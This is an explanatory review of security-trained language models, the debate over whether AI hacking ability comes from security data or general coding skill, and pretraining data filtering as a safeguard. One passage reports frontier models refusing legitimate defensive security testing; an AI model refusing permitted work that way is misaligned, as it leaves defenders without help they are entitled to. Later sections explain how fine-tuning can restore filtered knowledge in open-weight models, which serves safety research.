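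FineWeb's language filter estimates how likely a document is to be English and drops it if the score is below 0.65. Kassianik and colleagues give the example of a record for a flaw in MediaWiki, the software that runs Wikipedia. Its one full English sentence is crowded with version numbers, and the rest is dates, package names, repeated lines and web links. A security analyst needs most of those details, but they give the filter little evidence of English.

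Other filters measure perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss defined in the first section:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

If a model typically gives the next token a probability of one in 20, the perplexity is 20. A model trained on encyclopedia articles gives file names and version numbers very low probabilities, so a vulnerability record gets a high perplexity, as bad writing does. Yu and colleagues used a perplexity filter, but they inspected each source by hand and chose a separate limit for it.

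Some rules remove code directly. C4, an older web corpus, excludes every page that contains an opening curly bracket and every line that does not end in a punctuation mark such as a full stop. The `set_name` example from the first section would fail both tests, since its first line contains a curly bracket and its lines end in semicolons or brackets. Yu and colleagues switched off these two rules and kept the rest.

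Primus and RedSage still have some of this problem, because both teams took their web pages from FineWeb after its language filter had run. They had to add vulnerability records from other sources. Kassianik's team collected its own pages and dropped most of the usual filtering rules after finding that they removed useful security documents.

### Large gains on vulnerability records

If general models have seen few vulnerability records, training on security text should help most with questions about them. The results for Foundation-Sec-8B fit this explanation:

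| Test | What it measures | Llama 3.1 8B | Foundation-Sec-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root-cause mapping | Naming the CWE type that fits a CVE description | 0.630 | 0.720 |
| CTIBench multiple choice | Knowledge of threats and attackers | 0.623 | 0.662 |
| CyberMetric | General security knowledge | 0.848 | 0.848 |
| SecBench | Security knowledge and reasoning | 0.735 | 0.723 |
| MMLU | Knowledge of many subjects | 0.617 | 0.593 |

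The model scored slightly higher on root-cause mapping than the general 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which scored 0.709. The task involves no code; a model given the sentence "a missing bounds check lets a long name overwrite memory" should answer CWE-787. Many CVE records pair such a description with its label, so next-token training on them teaches this task directly.

The other models improved in a similar way. Yu and colleagues report that training on the full Primus corpus improved a combined security score by 15.88%. They calculated it by adding six scores and subtracting the average error on a seventh test, in which the model estimates a vulnerability's severity from its description:

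$$\text{before: } 3.565 - 1.271 = 2.294 \qquad \text{after: } 3.749 - 1.091 = 2.658$$

About half of the gain comes from the smaller severity error, and another quarter comes from the root-cause mapping score, which rose from 0.591 to 0.678. Subtracting the severity error also makes the percentage gain look larger, because it lowers the starting score. The six scores that are added together rose by only 5.2%.

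RedSage's best average on the nine public security tests was 81.30%, 5.59 points above Qwen3-8B's 75.71%. Root-cause mapping, where the score rose from 54.0% to 76.7%, accounted for 45% of that gain. One of the models that Levi and colleagues built from expert instructions improved from 50% to 81% on the same task, while its CyberMetric score rose only from 87.4% to 87.8%.

A model could also do well on root-cause mapping by memorising the answers, since the test and the corpora draw on the same public records. To guard against this, Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) removed the test's CVE records from their training material in *MiST*. Their 8-billion-parameter model still improved from 53.5% to about 74%, so memorised records probably don't explain most of the gain. They warn that paraphrases of the test material may have remained.

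### What the headline gains compare

RedSage's other headline figure, a gain of 5.05 points on general tests, compares it with the instruction-following version of Foundation-Sec-8B, not with the model it started from. Security pretraining lowered the general average of RedSage's base model from 70.86% to 69.23%. The improvement came after fine-tuning on security conversations and a large set of general instructions, and the general instructions are the more likely cause.

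The security results also depend on how the questions are asked. The Qwen3 base model, with no extra security training, averaged 80.81% when each question came with five worked examples, almost as high as the finished RedSage model's 81.30% without examples. Some of the 5.59-point gain may therefore come from learning how to answer the questions. When both base models were given five examples, security pretraining raised the average by 3.75 points.

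Foundation-Sec-8B's loss of 2.4 points on MMLU seems to be real, because Suryanto and colleagues repeated the comparison and found a loss of 2.7 points. Kassianik and colleagues consider the drop normal for this kind of training. RedSage's base model lost only 0.9 points, perhaps because its corpus included general pages.

### Results on code

Most of these tests are multiple choice or ask for a label. A model can pick the right definition of an out-of-bounds write from four options without being able to find such a bug in a program. Suryanto's team added 240 open questions, which tested explanations rather than working patches. A judge model marked RedSage's answers correct 7 percentage points more often than Qwen3-8B's.

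SecureBERT 2.0 is the only one of the four that its own developers tested on finding flaws in code. It is an encoder, which turns text into numbers for searching and sorting and does not write answers. In training, software hides some of the tokens, and the model predicts them from the words on both sides:

$$L_{\text{masked}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{\text{visible}})$$

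Here M is the set of hidden positions. In the repaired `set_name`, for example, the software might hide the `>=` and leave the rest of the line visible. In a separate test, the model's first guess was correct for 39% of hidden code tokens, compared with 56% of hidden nouns in security prose.

The team then fine-tuned SecureBERT 2.0 to label C and C++ functions as vulnerable or safe. Its accuracy was 65.5%, compared with about 54% for always answering "safe". Its F1 was 0.616, slightly below the 0.630 of an older model that flagged every function. CodeBERT, an earlier model trained on general code, reached 62.7% accuracy. SecureBERT 2.0 has a newer design than CodeBERT, and the team did not include a plain ModernBERT in this comparison, so the security corpus may not have contributed to the small advantage.

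Ovadia and colleagues tested the other three models on PrimeVul's pairs of flawed and repaired functions:

| Model | Pairs right, answering at once | Pairs right, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation-Sec-8B | 0.0% | 17.8% |
| Primus 8B | 0.3% | 13.4% |
| RedSage | 1.6% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, without security training | 2.0% | 13.0% |
| MiST-8B, the team's own model | 10.0% | 15.0% |

Every score is below the 25% expected from coin tosses. Scores rose when the models reasoned before answering, but the higher scores may reflect more varied guessing, because the table doesn't include the number of pairs that each model labelled the wrong way round. RedSage did no better than Qwen3-8B when answering immediately and only 1.8 points better when reasoning first, although it was far ahead on root-cause mapping.

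*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) cites a similar result from an earlier comparison, in which Lin and colleagues found that specialised models were not consistently better than general ones at detecting vulnerabilities in Java and C/C++ code.

### Which part of the corpus helped

Some teams trained separate models on parts of their data to see which parts mattered. Yu and colleagues found that the selected documents alone raised their combined score by 2.1%, the web pages alone by 11.5%, and both together by 15.9%. For RedSage, the selected documents helped more than the web pages, raising the base model's average by 3.64 points compared with 1.85, although they made up far less of the data.

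The two results may not conflict. Qwen3 may already have been trained on much of what was in RedSage's web pages, while the selected documents were closely related to root-cause mapping and included the CWE catalogue itself. The small set of selected documents raised the root-cause mapping score from 63.5% to 78.6%, while billions of tokens of general security web pages raised it only to 67.6%.

The form of the text matters too. For MiST, Ovadia and colleagues had a language model rewrite vulnerability records, detection rules and other documents as explanations, textbook chapters and questions with answers. A model trained on the rewritten text did better on nearly every test than one trained on about twice as much raw text. The rewriting supplied explanations that the original records often lack. But the raw corpus also contained additional documents, so the two training sets differed in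 content as well as form.

Small tests can miss a real effect or show a false one. *Cybersecurity Data Extraction from Common Crawl* (Mahara, 2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on Primus's web pages and gave it 100 multiple-choice questions on computer security. Over five versions of the test, the model averaged 31.2% before training and 30.6% after, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. With 100 questions, chance can easily move a score by four or five points, so this test could not have detected a modest gain. Chance could also explain the four points that RedSage's base model gained on the same questions.

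These experiments all compared sources or styles of text. None removed only the code or only the prose from a corpus, so they can't show what the code contributed. Chen and colleagues did train a model on exploits, but they tested it only on writing exploits.

### The case for local models

Developers of specialised models argue that defenders need models they can run on their own computers. Security teams work with alerts, logs and details of unfixed flaws that they may not want, or be allowed, to send to an outside company. A model with 8 billion parameters can run on a consumer graphics card, so teams can use it without sending private data elsewhere.

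Researchers also complain about refusals. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports that models such as GPT-5.4 refused to continue in two or three out of five legitimate attempts to test a system's defences. The sample is very small, and the paper argues for specialised models. Kassianik and colleagues add that serious attackers have the means to train private models, so limits on commercial models may hinder defenders more than attackers.

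Much of this argument applies to any open-weight model, whether or not it was trained on security text. On RedSage's nine public tests, the general-purpose Qwen3-32B averaged 82.31%, slightly above RedSage, and an organisation with better hardware could run it just as privately. Extra security training lets a small model come close to one four times its size and do better on a few tasks. On root-cause mapping, for example, RedSage scored 76.7%, compared with 65.6% for Qwen3-32B and 74.2% for GPT-5.

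The lack of code also matters less for some tasks defenders want done. In pilots, Cisco uses Foundation-Sec-8B to summarise alerts, assemble incident timelines and draft reports, which mostly involves reading and writing prose.

An organisation with its own labelled examples may also get better results from fine-tuning a specialised model than a general one. After fine-tuning on attack techniques in threat reports, Foundation-Sec-8B beat a similarly sized general model by more than 10% in Cisco's internal tests. When Ovadia and colleagues fine-tuned MiST and the original Qwen models on code from PrimeVul's training set, the MiST models gained more at both sizes, with and without written reasoning.

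## How much does hacking ability depend on security data?

The specialised models in the previous section trained on billions of tokens of security text and still struggled to distinguish flawed functions from repaired ones. But general-purpose models have become very good at finding and exploiting flaws. There are two broad explanations for this ability. The security-data view is that a model learns to hack mainly from exploits, vulnerability reports and practice on hacking tasks. The general-skill view is that most of the ability comes from ordinary programming and long debugging sessions, and that security material adds fairly little.

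Companies that build security models act on the assumption that security data supplies something general training doesn't. For example, Alibaba Security AGI Lab's *XekRung Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers generated security training data on a large scale and used continued pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train it for security work.

The general-skill view is plausible because debugging and hacking overlap. Suppose a program that uses the `set_name` function from the first section crashes occasionally. An engineer with no interest in security would reproduce the crash, notice that a neighbouring value in memory had changed, trace the change to the copy and see that nothing checks the length. An attacker looking for a flaw does much the same work. The engineer then adds the missing check, while the attacker has to work out whether overwriting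 that memory gives any control over the program, despite the protections in modern systems. General programming practice might therefore help a model more with finding flaws than with exploiting them.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published one of the few direct comparisons of a model with and without security data. It was about to release Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task.

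According to Moonshot's announcement, as reported by Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model steadily got better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as the company scaled up post-training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related content in the general mid-training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both from the training of the version it planned to release and kept the general coding tasks. The company said it aimed not to release weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026).

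Moonshot also trained a comparison version without the removal. According to Antipov (2026), in *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса*, both versions followed the same training scheme, and Moonshot tested them on an internal benchmark called xdev-bench-hard. Its tasks recreate real flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and the mail server Exim. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It must write an exploit that runs arbitrary code in an isolated environment, and retrieve a hidden string as proof. It gets up to three attempts at each task, with no strict limit on time or output length.

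| Model | Security data in mid-training and reinforcement learning | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Not reported | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, comparison version | Kept | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, released version | Removed | 81.0% |

### Two ways to read the scores

Measured against K3, the removal cost little. The comparison version gained 57.2 points over K3 and the released version gained 47.7:

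$$\frac{81.0 - 33.3}{90.5 - 33.3} = \frac{47.7}{57.2} \approx 0.83$$

About 83% of the improvement therefore remained without the security data, which fits the general-skill view. But the model's failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19.0%, which is arguably a large effect if the goal is to make the model fail at hacking.

Both calculations are correct. They differ because the comparison version had almost reached the top of the scale, where a few points make up a small part of the total gain but a large part of the remaining failures. One way to allow for this is to use odds, the ratio of solved to unsolved tasks. The odds are about 0.50 for K3, 4.26 for the released version and 9.53 for the comparison version. On a logarithmic scale, the surviving share of the gain is smaller:

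$$\frac{\ln 4.26 - \ln 0.50}{\ln 9.53 - \ln 0.50} \approx 0.73$$

Allowing three attempts also narrows the gap between strong models. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model that succeeds with probability p on each attempt would solve this share of the tasks:

$$1 - (1 - p)^3$$

Solving for p gives a success rate per attempt of about 13% for K3, 43% for the released version and 54% for the comparison version. By this measure, the released version keeps about 72% of the comparison version's gain over K3. These rates are rough because real tasks vary in difficulty, but they show how much the 83% figure depends on how Moonshot counted success.

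The test may also have been very small. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds a fourth score, 85.7% for a rival open model from DeepSeek. All four scores match whole numbers of tasks out of 21: 7 for K3, 17 for the released version, 18 for DeepSeek's model and 19 for the comparison version. A test with 42 or 63 tasks would fit as well. If there were 21, the removal lowered the model's score by two tasks. Assuming independent results, two equally able models would show a gap at least that large in the same direction about a quarter of the time. The released version's gain of ten tasks over K3 is much harder to attribute to chance.

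### Knowledge left over from pretraining

The 83% measures how much of an improvement survived. It doesn't measure how much of the model's whole ability is independent of security data, because K3 could already solve a third of the tasks, and K3.1 Pro started with everything K3 had learned. Moonshot has not reported filtering K3's original pretraining data, so the released version had probably trained on many public patches and exploits before the removal began.

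The security-data view could still be right. K3 may have learned a good deal about vulnerabilities in pretraining but failed to apply it because it lost track of long tasks or stopped too early. Later training on ordinary coding could then have enabled K3.1 Pro to apply what it had learned in pretraining. In that case, general training would explain the jump in scores, but only because the pretraining data included security code. The same objection applies to OpenAI's worst-case experiment with gpt-oss, since that model's earlier training had also included security material.

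The boundary of "security data" is also unclear. A programmer might add the length check to `set_name` with the message "fix crash on long names" and never mention security. The same change with a CVE number attached would probably be removed, although a model could learn the same thing from its code. Moonshot kept ordinary debugging work, so its released model may still have learned from patches like the first one. The comparison therefore tests the removal of whatever Moonshot's filter recognised as security data.

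Several features of the test probably made the removed data look less important than it is. The comparison version had only 9.5 points left to gain, so harder tasks might have shown a wider gap. The hint and the source code spared both versions much of the work of finding the flaw. With no strict time limit, a model could also work out by trial and error what another model remembered from training. Antipov warns against concluding from the 81% that Kimi could break into eight out of ten programs.

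K3's own results are some evidence against the general-skill view. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that K3 came close to the leading Western models on popular benchmarks but lagged far behind them on hacking in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. K3 also lagged in mathematics, however, so the popular benchmarks may have overstated its general ability.

### What Anthropic says about Mythos Preview

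Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made the best-known statement of the general-skill view when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that the company had not explicitly trained the model to find and exploit flaws. They called its ability to do so a "downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", and said the same improvements made the model better at patching.

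Mythos Preview was much better at writing exploits than Claude Opus 4.6. Carlini and colleagues had earlier asked Opus 4.6 to write exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference on ExploitGym, a public benchmark with 898 known flaws. Within two hours per task, Opus 4.6 exploited the intended flaw in 15 cases and Mythos Preview in 157. The UK's AI Security Institute also found Mythos Preview to be an improvement on earlier models.

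Mythos Preview's search for vulnerabilities looks a lot like debugging. Carlini and colleagues gave it a program and a short request to find a vulnerability. It typically read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check, sometimes adding debugging code or using a debugger. If the guess was wrong, it tried another idea. A model that had learned persistence from ordinary software work would have an advantage at this task, whatever it had read about security.

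Carlini and colleagues point out that a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about. Mythos Preview's success with such flaws therefore rules out simple recall. The model could still have learned from examples, since people who study old exploits also find new flaws. Cheng and colleagues describe a similarly ambiguous case. For one known flaw in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, Mythos Preview used a method that two human experts had discussed and dismissed as too complex. One of them said there was no public information about the method. But less reliable public exploits for the same flaw did exist, and the model may have learned from those.

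Also, the statement about training could be true even if the model got plenty of practice at hacking. Moonshot hadn't set out to teach hacking either, yet it found security material in its mid-training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Anthropic's figures are good evidence that hacking ability rose sharply alongside general ability, but much weaker evidence of the cause, because Anthropic didn't report results for a version of Mythos Preview trained without the security material.

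### The attempt to hold back Opus 4.7

About a week later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model for general use. In the announcement, Anthropic wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", meaning it tried to lower the model's hacking ability without lowering its other skills. The announcement doesn't describe the method or compare the model with one trained without those efforts.

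The public evidence suggests that better coding does not automatically bring better hacking. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 was notably better than Opus 4.6 at advanced software engineering. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the model's safety documentation in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judged its hacking ability to be similar to that of Opus 4.6.

Anthropic's efforts may have worked, in which case a developer can partly separate hacking skill from coding skill. Or the improvement in coding may have been too small, or of the wrong kind, to affect hacking. Opus 4.7 also wasn't weak on every test. When Cheng and colleagues had models attack 12 flawed smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency), Opus 4.7 broke one that no other model except Mythos Preview could break.

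### Opus 5, without training on cyber tasks

Anthropic was more definite about Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* states that the company "intentionally avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks", as it had with the previous model, Opus 4.8. The model's *System Card* (2026), which covers its testing and safety, uses slightly weaker wording. It says that Anthropic "did not deliberately train" the model on such tasks, and that any hacking skill "likely" comes from general improvements, which is an inference from what Anthropic left out. Both statements are about tasks, and Opus 5's training data still included public information from the internet, where patches and exploits are common.

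The system card compares Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is a later model than Mythos Preview and was Anthropic's strongest at hacking when Opus 5 came out. Anthropic turned off the models' safeguards for these tests, so refusals shouldn't explain the differences. The last column below shows how far Opus 5 moved from Opus 4.8's score towards Mythos 5's.

| Test and measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of the gap Opus 5 closed |
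|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: triggered at least a memory error | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| OSS-Fuzz: took full control of the program | 0 targets | 4 targets | 13 targets | 31% |
| Firefox 147: made at least partial progress | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 87% |
| Firefox 147: wrote a working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
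| CyScenarioBench: completed multi-stage attacks | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

In the OSS-Fuzz test, a model had to find a flaw in one of about 830 open-source software targets, with no clues, and then develop an exploit for it. Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but far behind at exploiting them. Anthropic draws the same conclusion from the Firefox test, but the models in that test received the crashes in advance. The Firefox test's partial-progress score measures the early steps of exploitation and gives little information about which models could have found the flaws.

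The best evidence in Anthropic's documents for the general-skill view is the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. Anthropic avoided training either model on cyber tasks, yet the number of working Firefox exploits rose from 22 to 131 in 250 attempts. Deliberate training on hacking can't explain that increase, but newer training data might explain some of it. The Firefox flaws had public fixes by early April 2026, and Opus 5's training data extends to May, so the model could have trained on those patches. This is less of a problem for ExploitBench, which gives every model the patch as part of the task.

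Comparing Opus 5 with Mythos 5 gives the security-data view more support. According to the system card, Opus 5 matched or beat Mythos 5 on many general tests, and Anthropic's announcement reports that it surpassed all other models on one difficult set of software engineering tasks. If coding skill determined hacking skill, Opus 5 should have written about as many exploits as Mythos 5, but it wrote fewer. Leaving cyber tasks out of Opus 5's training could explain the gap. However, the announcement doesn't say whether Mythos 5 was deliberately trained on such tasks, and if it wasn't, its lead must have another cause. The two models may also differ in size and in many other ways.

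In an outside test reported by Anthropic, the AI Security Institute had an early version of Opus 5 attack three simulated networks with common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords. Opus 5 performed about as well overall as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. It fully compromised the first network in eight of ten attempts. On the second, its best attempt reached step 22 of 23, one further than any earlier model, but it completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models. It did not finish the third, a simulated industrial plant, which only Mythos Preview has completed.

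These attacks require a model to keep a long series of steps in order, and nobody was defending the networks. General planning skill may be enough for that, while writing a difficult browser exploit may depend more on specialised practice. The CyScenarioBench result doesn't fit this explanation well. That test also consists of long attacks, with simulated monitoring that responds, and Mythos 5 was clearly ahead. However, Anthropic used only nine of its challenges, so a few could account for much of the gap.

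### An experiment that would separate the two views

Moonshot's comparison comes closest to a proper test because it changed one thing and tried to keep the rest of the training the same. The missing part is a model that never saw recognisable security data at any stage. A complete experiment would need four versions with the same design:

| Security data in pretraining | Security data in later training | Kimi's result |
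|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 90.5% |
| Kept, as far as anyone has reported | Removed | 81.0% |
| Removed | Kept | No such version |
| Removed | Removed | No such version |

The last version matters most. If it still solved about 80% of the tasks, general coding and debugging would be enough to produce most of the hacking ability. If it solved only 30%, that would mean Kimi's apparently general skill had relied on security code from pretraining. The third version would show whether practice late in training can make up for a lack of examples early on.

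Researchers should also train each version with different amounts of general coding practice. If the general-skill view is right, the versions without security data would improve almost as fast as the others as that practice increased, whereas if the security-data view is right, they would level off early. General practice might also help very little until a model has seen a small amount of security code, and a great deal after that. Removing different fractions of the security data, such as 90%, 99% and all of it, would show how much the model needs.

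The data that replaces the removed security data needs to be chosen carefully. Zhao and colleagues' study of code and mathematics ran into this problem because removing programs made room for more mathematics. Here the best replacement would be ordinary code and debugging records of similar length, language and difficulty. Researchers would also have to decide in advance how to handle patches like the "fix crash on long names" one. Training one set of models with such patches and another without them would test whether they are an important source of hacking ability.

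The test should score finding and exploiting flaws separately, use flaws made public after the training data ends, and include tasks that the best version usually fails. It would also need to be much larger than Moonshot's appears to be. Researchers would need roughly 200 tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 90.5% to 81.0% at the usual significance level. ExploitGym is several times that size, but its flaws are now public.

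The main obstacle is cost, because this experiment requires at least two pretraining runs from scratch, whereas Moonshot could start from an existing model. Small models would be cheaper, but they may be unable to do the hard tasks whatever data they train on. Carlini and colleagues found that even Opus 4.6 had a success rate close to zero at developing exploits by itself. Researchers with small models would have to use easier tasks, such as locating a missing check or triggering a crash, where general debugging skill is most likely to be enough.

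## Can filtering training data limit hacking ability?

Data filtering means removing chosen material from the training data so that a model doesn't learn from it. Researchers could filter out security data to find out where hacking ability comes from, but developers can also do it to make a model less dangerous. Training a model only to refuse dangerous requests leaves the knowledge in place, and users often find ways around the refusals. A filtered model should have much less of that knowledge for them to extract. The best evidence for this comes from biology and medicine, and some of the reasons filtering worked there may not apply to hacking.

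### How a filter works

The developer first defines the target, the knowledge or skill the model should lack. Biology sometimes offers a clear boundary. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the training data for Evo 2, a model of genomes, excludes viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. The data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excludes a large set of viral proteins. Sequence databases normally record which organism a sequence came from, so a developer can find these entries by label. Code has no equivalent label. The patch for `set_name`, for example, shows both how to program safely and where the flaw was.

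Experts also disagree about which security knowledge is dangerous. WMDP, a widely used multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, has a section on cybersecurity. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), researchers checked 128 of its questions by hand and judged that 20 of them covered ordinary computing, such as which command changes a file's permissions. A model that had lost only dangerous knowledge should therefore score above the 25% expected from guessing. The model in that study, Gemma 2 9B, originally scored 58%. If it guessed on the 108 dangerous questions and still got 58% of the others right, its score would be

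$$\frac{0.25 \times 108 + 0.58 \times 20}{128} \approx 0.30$$

The ordinary questions are probably easier than average, and if the model got all 20 right, the figure would be 37%. A score of 25% would suggest that the model had lost harmless knowledge too.

Once the target is clear, software gives each document a score for how likely it is to belong to the target. The scoring method can be as simple as a list of keywords or as expensive as a large language model that reads every page. The developer then sets a threshold and removes everything that scores above it. Suppose that a corpus has a million documents and that 10,000 of them teach attacks (all the figures are invented):

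| Threshold | Attack documents removed | Harmless documents removed | Attack documents left |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 9,000 | 19,800 | 1,000 |
| Low | 9,900 | 99,000 | 100 |

Most of the removed documents are harmless in both cases, because harmless documents are much more common. Lowering the threshold removes 900 more attack documents but also another 79,200 harmless ones.

Finally, the developer trains a model on the remaining text, ideally alongside an identical model trained on the same amount of unfiltered text. Comparing the two shows how much of the target ability the filter prevented and how much it weakened other skills. Skills in neighbouring subjects are the most likely to be weakened, such as ordinary biology when the target is biological weapons.

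### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Their filtering targeted the knowledge covered by WMDP's biology section, whose questions are harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons.

A language model first extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks, and the filter flagged the rest. In the two-stage version of the filter, a small classifier then selected which flagged documents to remove, which added less than 1% to the compute used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which came to 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in a shorter mid-training stage. All the models trained on the same number of tokens,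 550 billion.

Always picking the longest answer would score 46% on the original test, so a model could do fairly well without knowing any biology. The researchers therefore made two more versions. One left out the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and the other never showed the model the choices side by side. On the second version, the filtered models scored about the same as random guessing. They showed no measurable loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

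The researchers then fine-tuned the models on text about the target subject for up to 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens. The filtered models still knew less about the subject than the unfiltered model had before fine-tuning, and they resisted the fine-tuning more than ten times longer than models with safeguards added after training. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues retested two of the models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) and argue that the missing knowledge may explain little or none of this resistance. Fine-tuning can add removed knowledge back, so filtering an open-weight model's training data can delay a determined user but isn't guaranteed to stop one.

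O'Brien's models were also weak by the standards of their time. The team trained them only until the unfiltered version got half of the original biology questions right. The tests measured whether the models knew certain facts, not whether they could carry out a task.

### A one-third reduction at Anthropic

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, ran a similar experiment at Anthropic to filter out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered the model's score on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, which they call a 33% reduction.

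A drop of 2.9 points looks much smaller than a third. But each question had four choices, so a model that knew nothing would still score about 25%. Only the part of the score above 25% reflects knowledge:

$$1 - \frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = 1 - \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.33$$

If the model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is k + 0.25(1 − k). A score of 33.7% then corresponds to knowing 11.6% of the answers, and 30.8% to knowing 7.7%. By this estimate, the filter removed a third of the model's knowledge, which was small to begin with. The estimate is fairly rough because each score has a margin of 0.4 points. If both scores were off by that much in opposite directions, the true reduction could be as low as 25% or as high as 41%.

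The model showed no significant loss of performance in prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge or ordinary chemistry and biology. Stricter filtering thresholds mainly reduced performance in chemistry and biology. The code result is only weak evidence that a cybersecurity filter would preserve coding ability, because this filter was designed to remove text about weapons, not security patches.

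The team also found that a good classifier doesn't always make a good filter. They compared six scoring methods on test documents written by language models. A large model that followed written rules was the most accurate, with an F1 of 0.96, but it was too expensive to run on the whole corpus. A much smaller fine-tuned model reached 0.94. Using the large model to double-check the small one produced a filter that slightly increased the score for harmful knowledge instead of lowering it. The researchers suspect that real web pages differ too much from the test documents.

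### Filtering single tokens

A document can be harmless except for one paragraph. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep that paragraph or discard the harmless text with it. Keeping it can matter, because a model can evidently learn from scattered fragments. OpenAI's GPT-2 learned a little French from short quotations in English web pages.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried removing only the relevant tokens. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. A classifier labelled each token using the words on both sides of it, since a word like "virus" may refer to a disease or to malicious software.

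In one version, called loss masking, the model could read the medical tokens but did not train to predict them. If K is the set of positions that remain, the loss from the first section becomes

$$L_K(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{t \in K} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

The other version, called removal, also replaced each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never saw it at all.

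The effect grew with the size of the model. At 1.8 billion parameters, the largest size tested, token removal caused a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" on medical text, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. This means that a model trained on unfiltered text would need only one 7,000th of the computing power to predict medical text equally well. It doesn't mean that the filtered model knew 7,000 times less, because loss falls very slowly as computing power C increases. Suppose, for illustration, that the loss is proportional to C to the power of −0.05. The two slowdowns would then raise the loss by

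$$7000^{0.05} \approx 1.56 \qquad 30^{0.05} \approx 1.19$$

or 56% and 19%. That is still a large difference. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores and had no noticeable effect on more distant subjects.

In a separate set of runs, Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters and varied the share of tokens they filtered from 3% to 50%. Filtering tokens reduced the models' ability in biology less than filtering documents did, when both methods reduced ability in medicine by the same amount.

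*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) compared the two methods again on models with up to about 1 billion parameters. In the largest models, with each filter covering 20% of the tokens, document filtering raised the loss on medical questions by 1.27 and on biology questions by 0.44, while token filtering raised them by 3.04 and 1.01. Token filtering did much more damage to medicine, but under both methods the loss rose about three times as much on medicine as on biology. These figures don't contradict Rathi and Radford, who compared filters that did equal damage to medicine. A document filter strict enough to raise the medical loss by 3.04 might have raised the biology loss by more than 1.01.

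Token filtering needs accurate labels. The best classifier that Rathi and Radford built disagreed with their reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and adding a few more errors made the filter much less effective. A lower threshold could make up for a poor classifier if the model was large enough, but the model then lost more of its other abilities. Labels for security code have often been much less accurate, as in the BigVul dataset.

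It is also unclear how to apply the method to code, because removing a line can make a safe program unsafe, while removing words from a medical article usually just leaves it incomplete. If a filter removed the length check from the patched `set_name` because it belonged to a security fix, the flawed version would remain, and the model would learn to write that instead.

### What carries over to hacking

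Expert reviews disagree on whether filtering will work for cybersecurity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes changes to pretraining data as an effective way to limit knowledge of how to create cyber or biological attacks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an open question whether filtering works when harmful and useful abilities are closely intertwined, such as offensive hacking and defensive security. The second view fits the published experiments better, because the strongest of them tested filtering in biology, weapons or medicine rather than cybersecurity.

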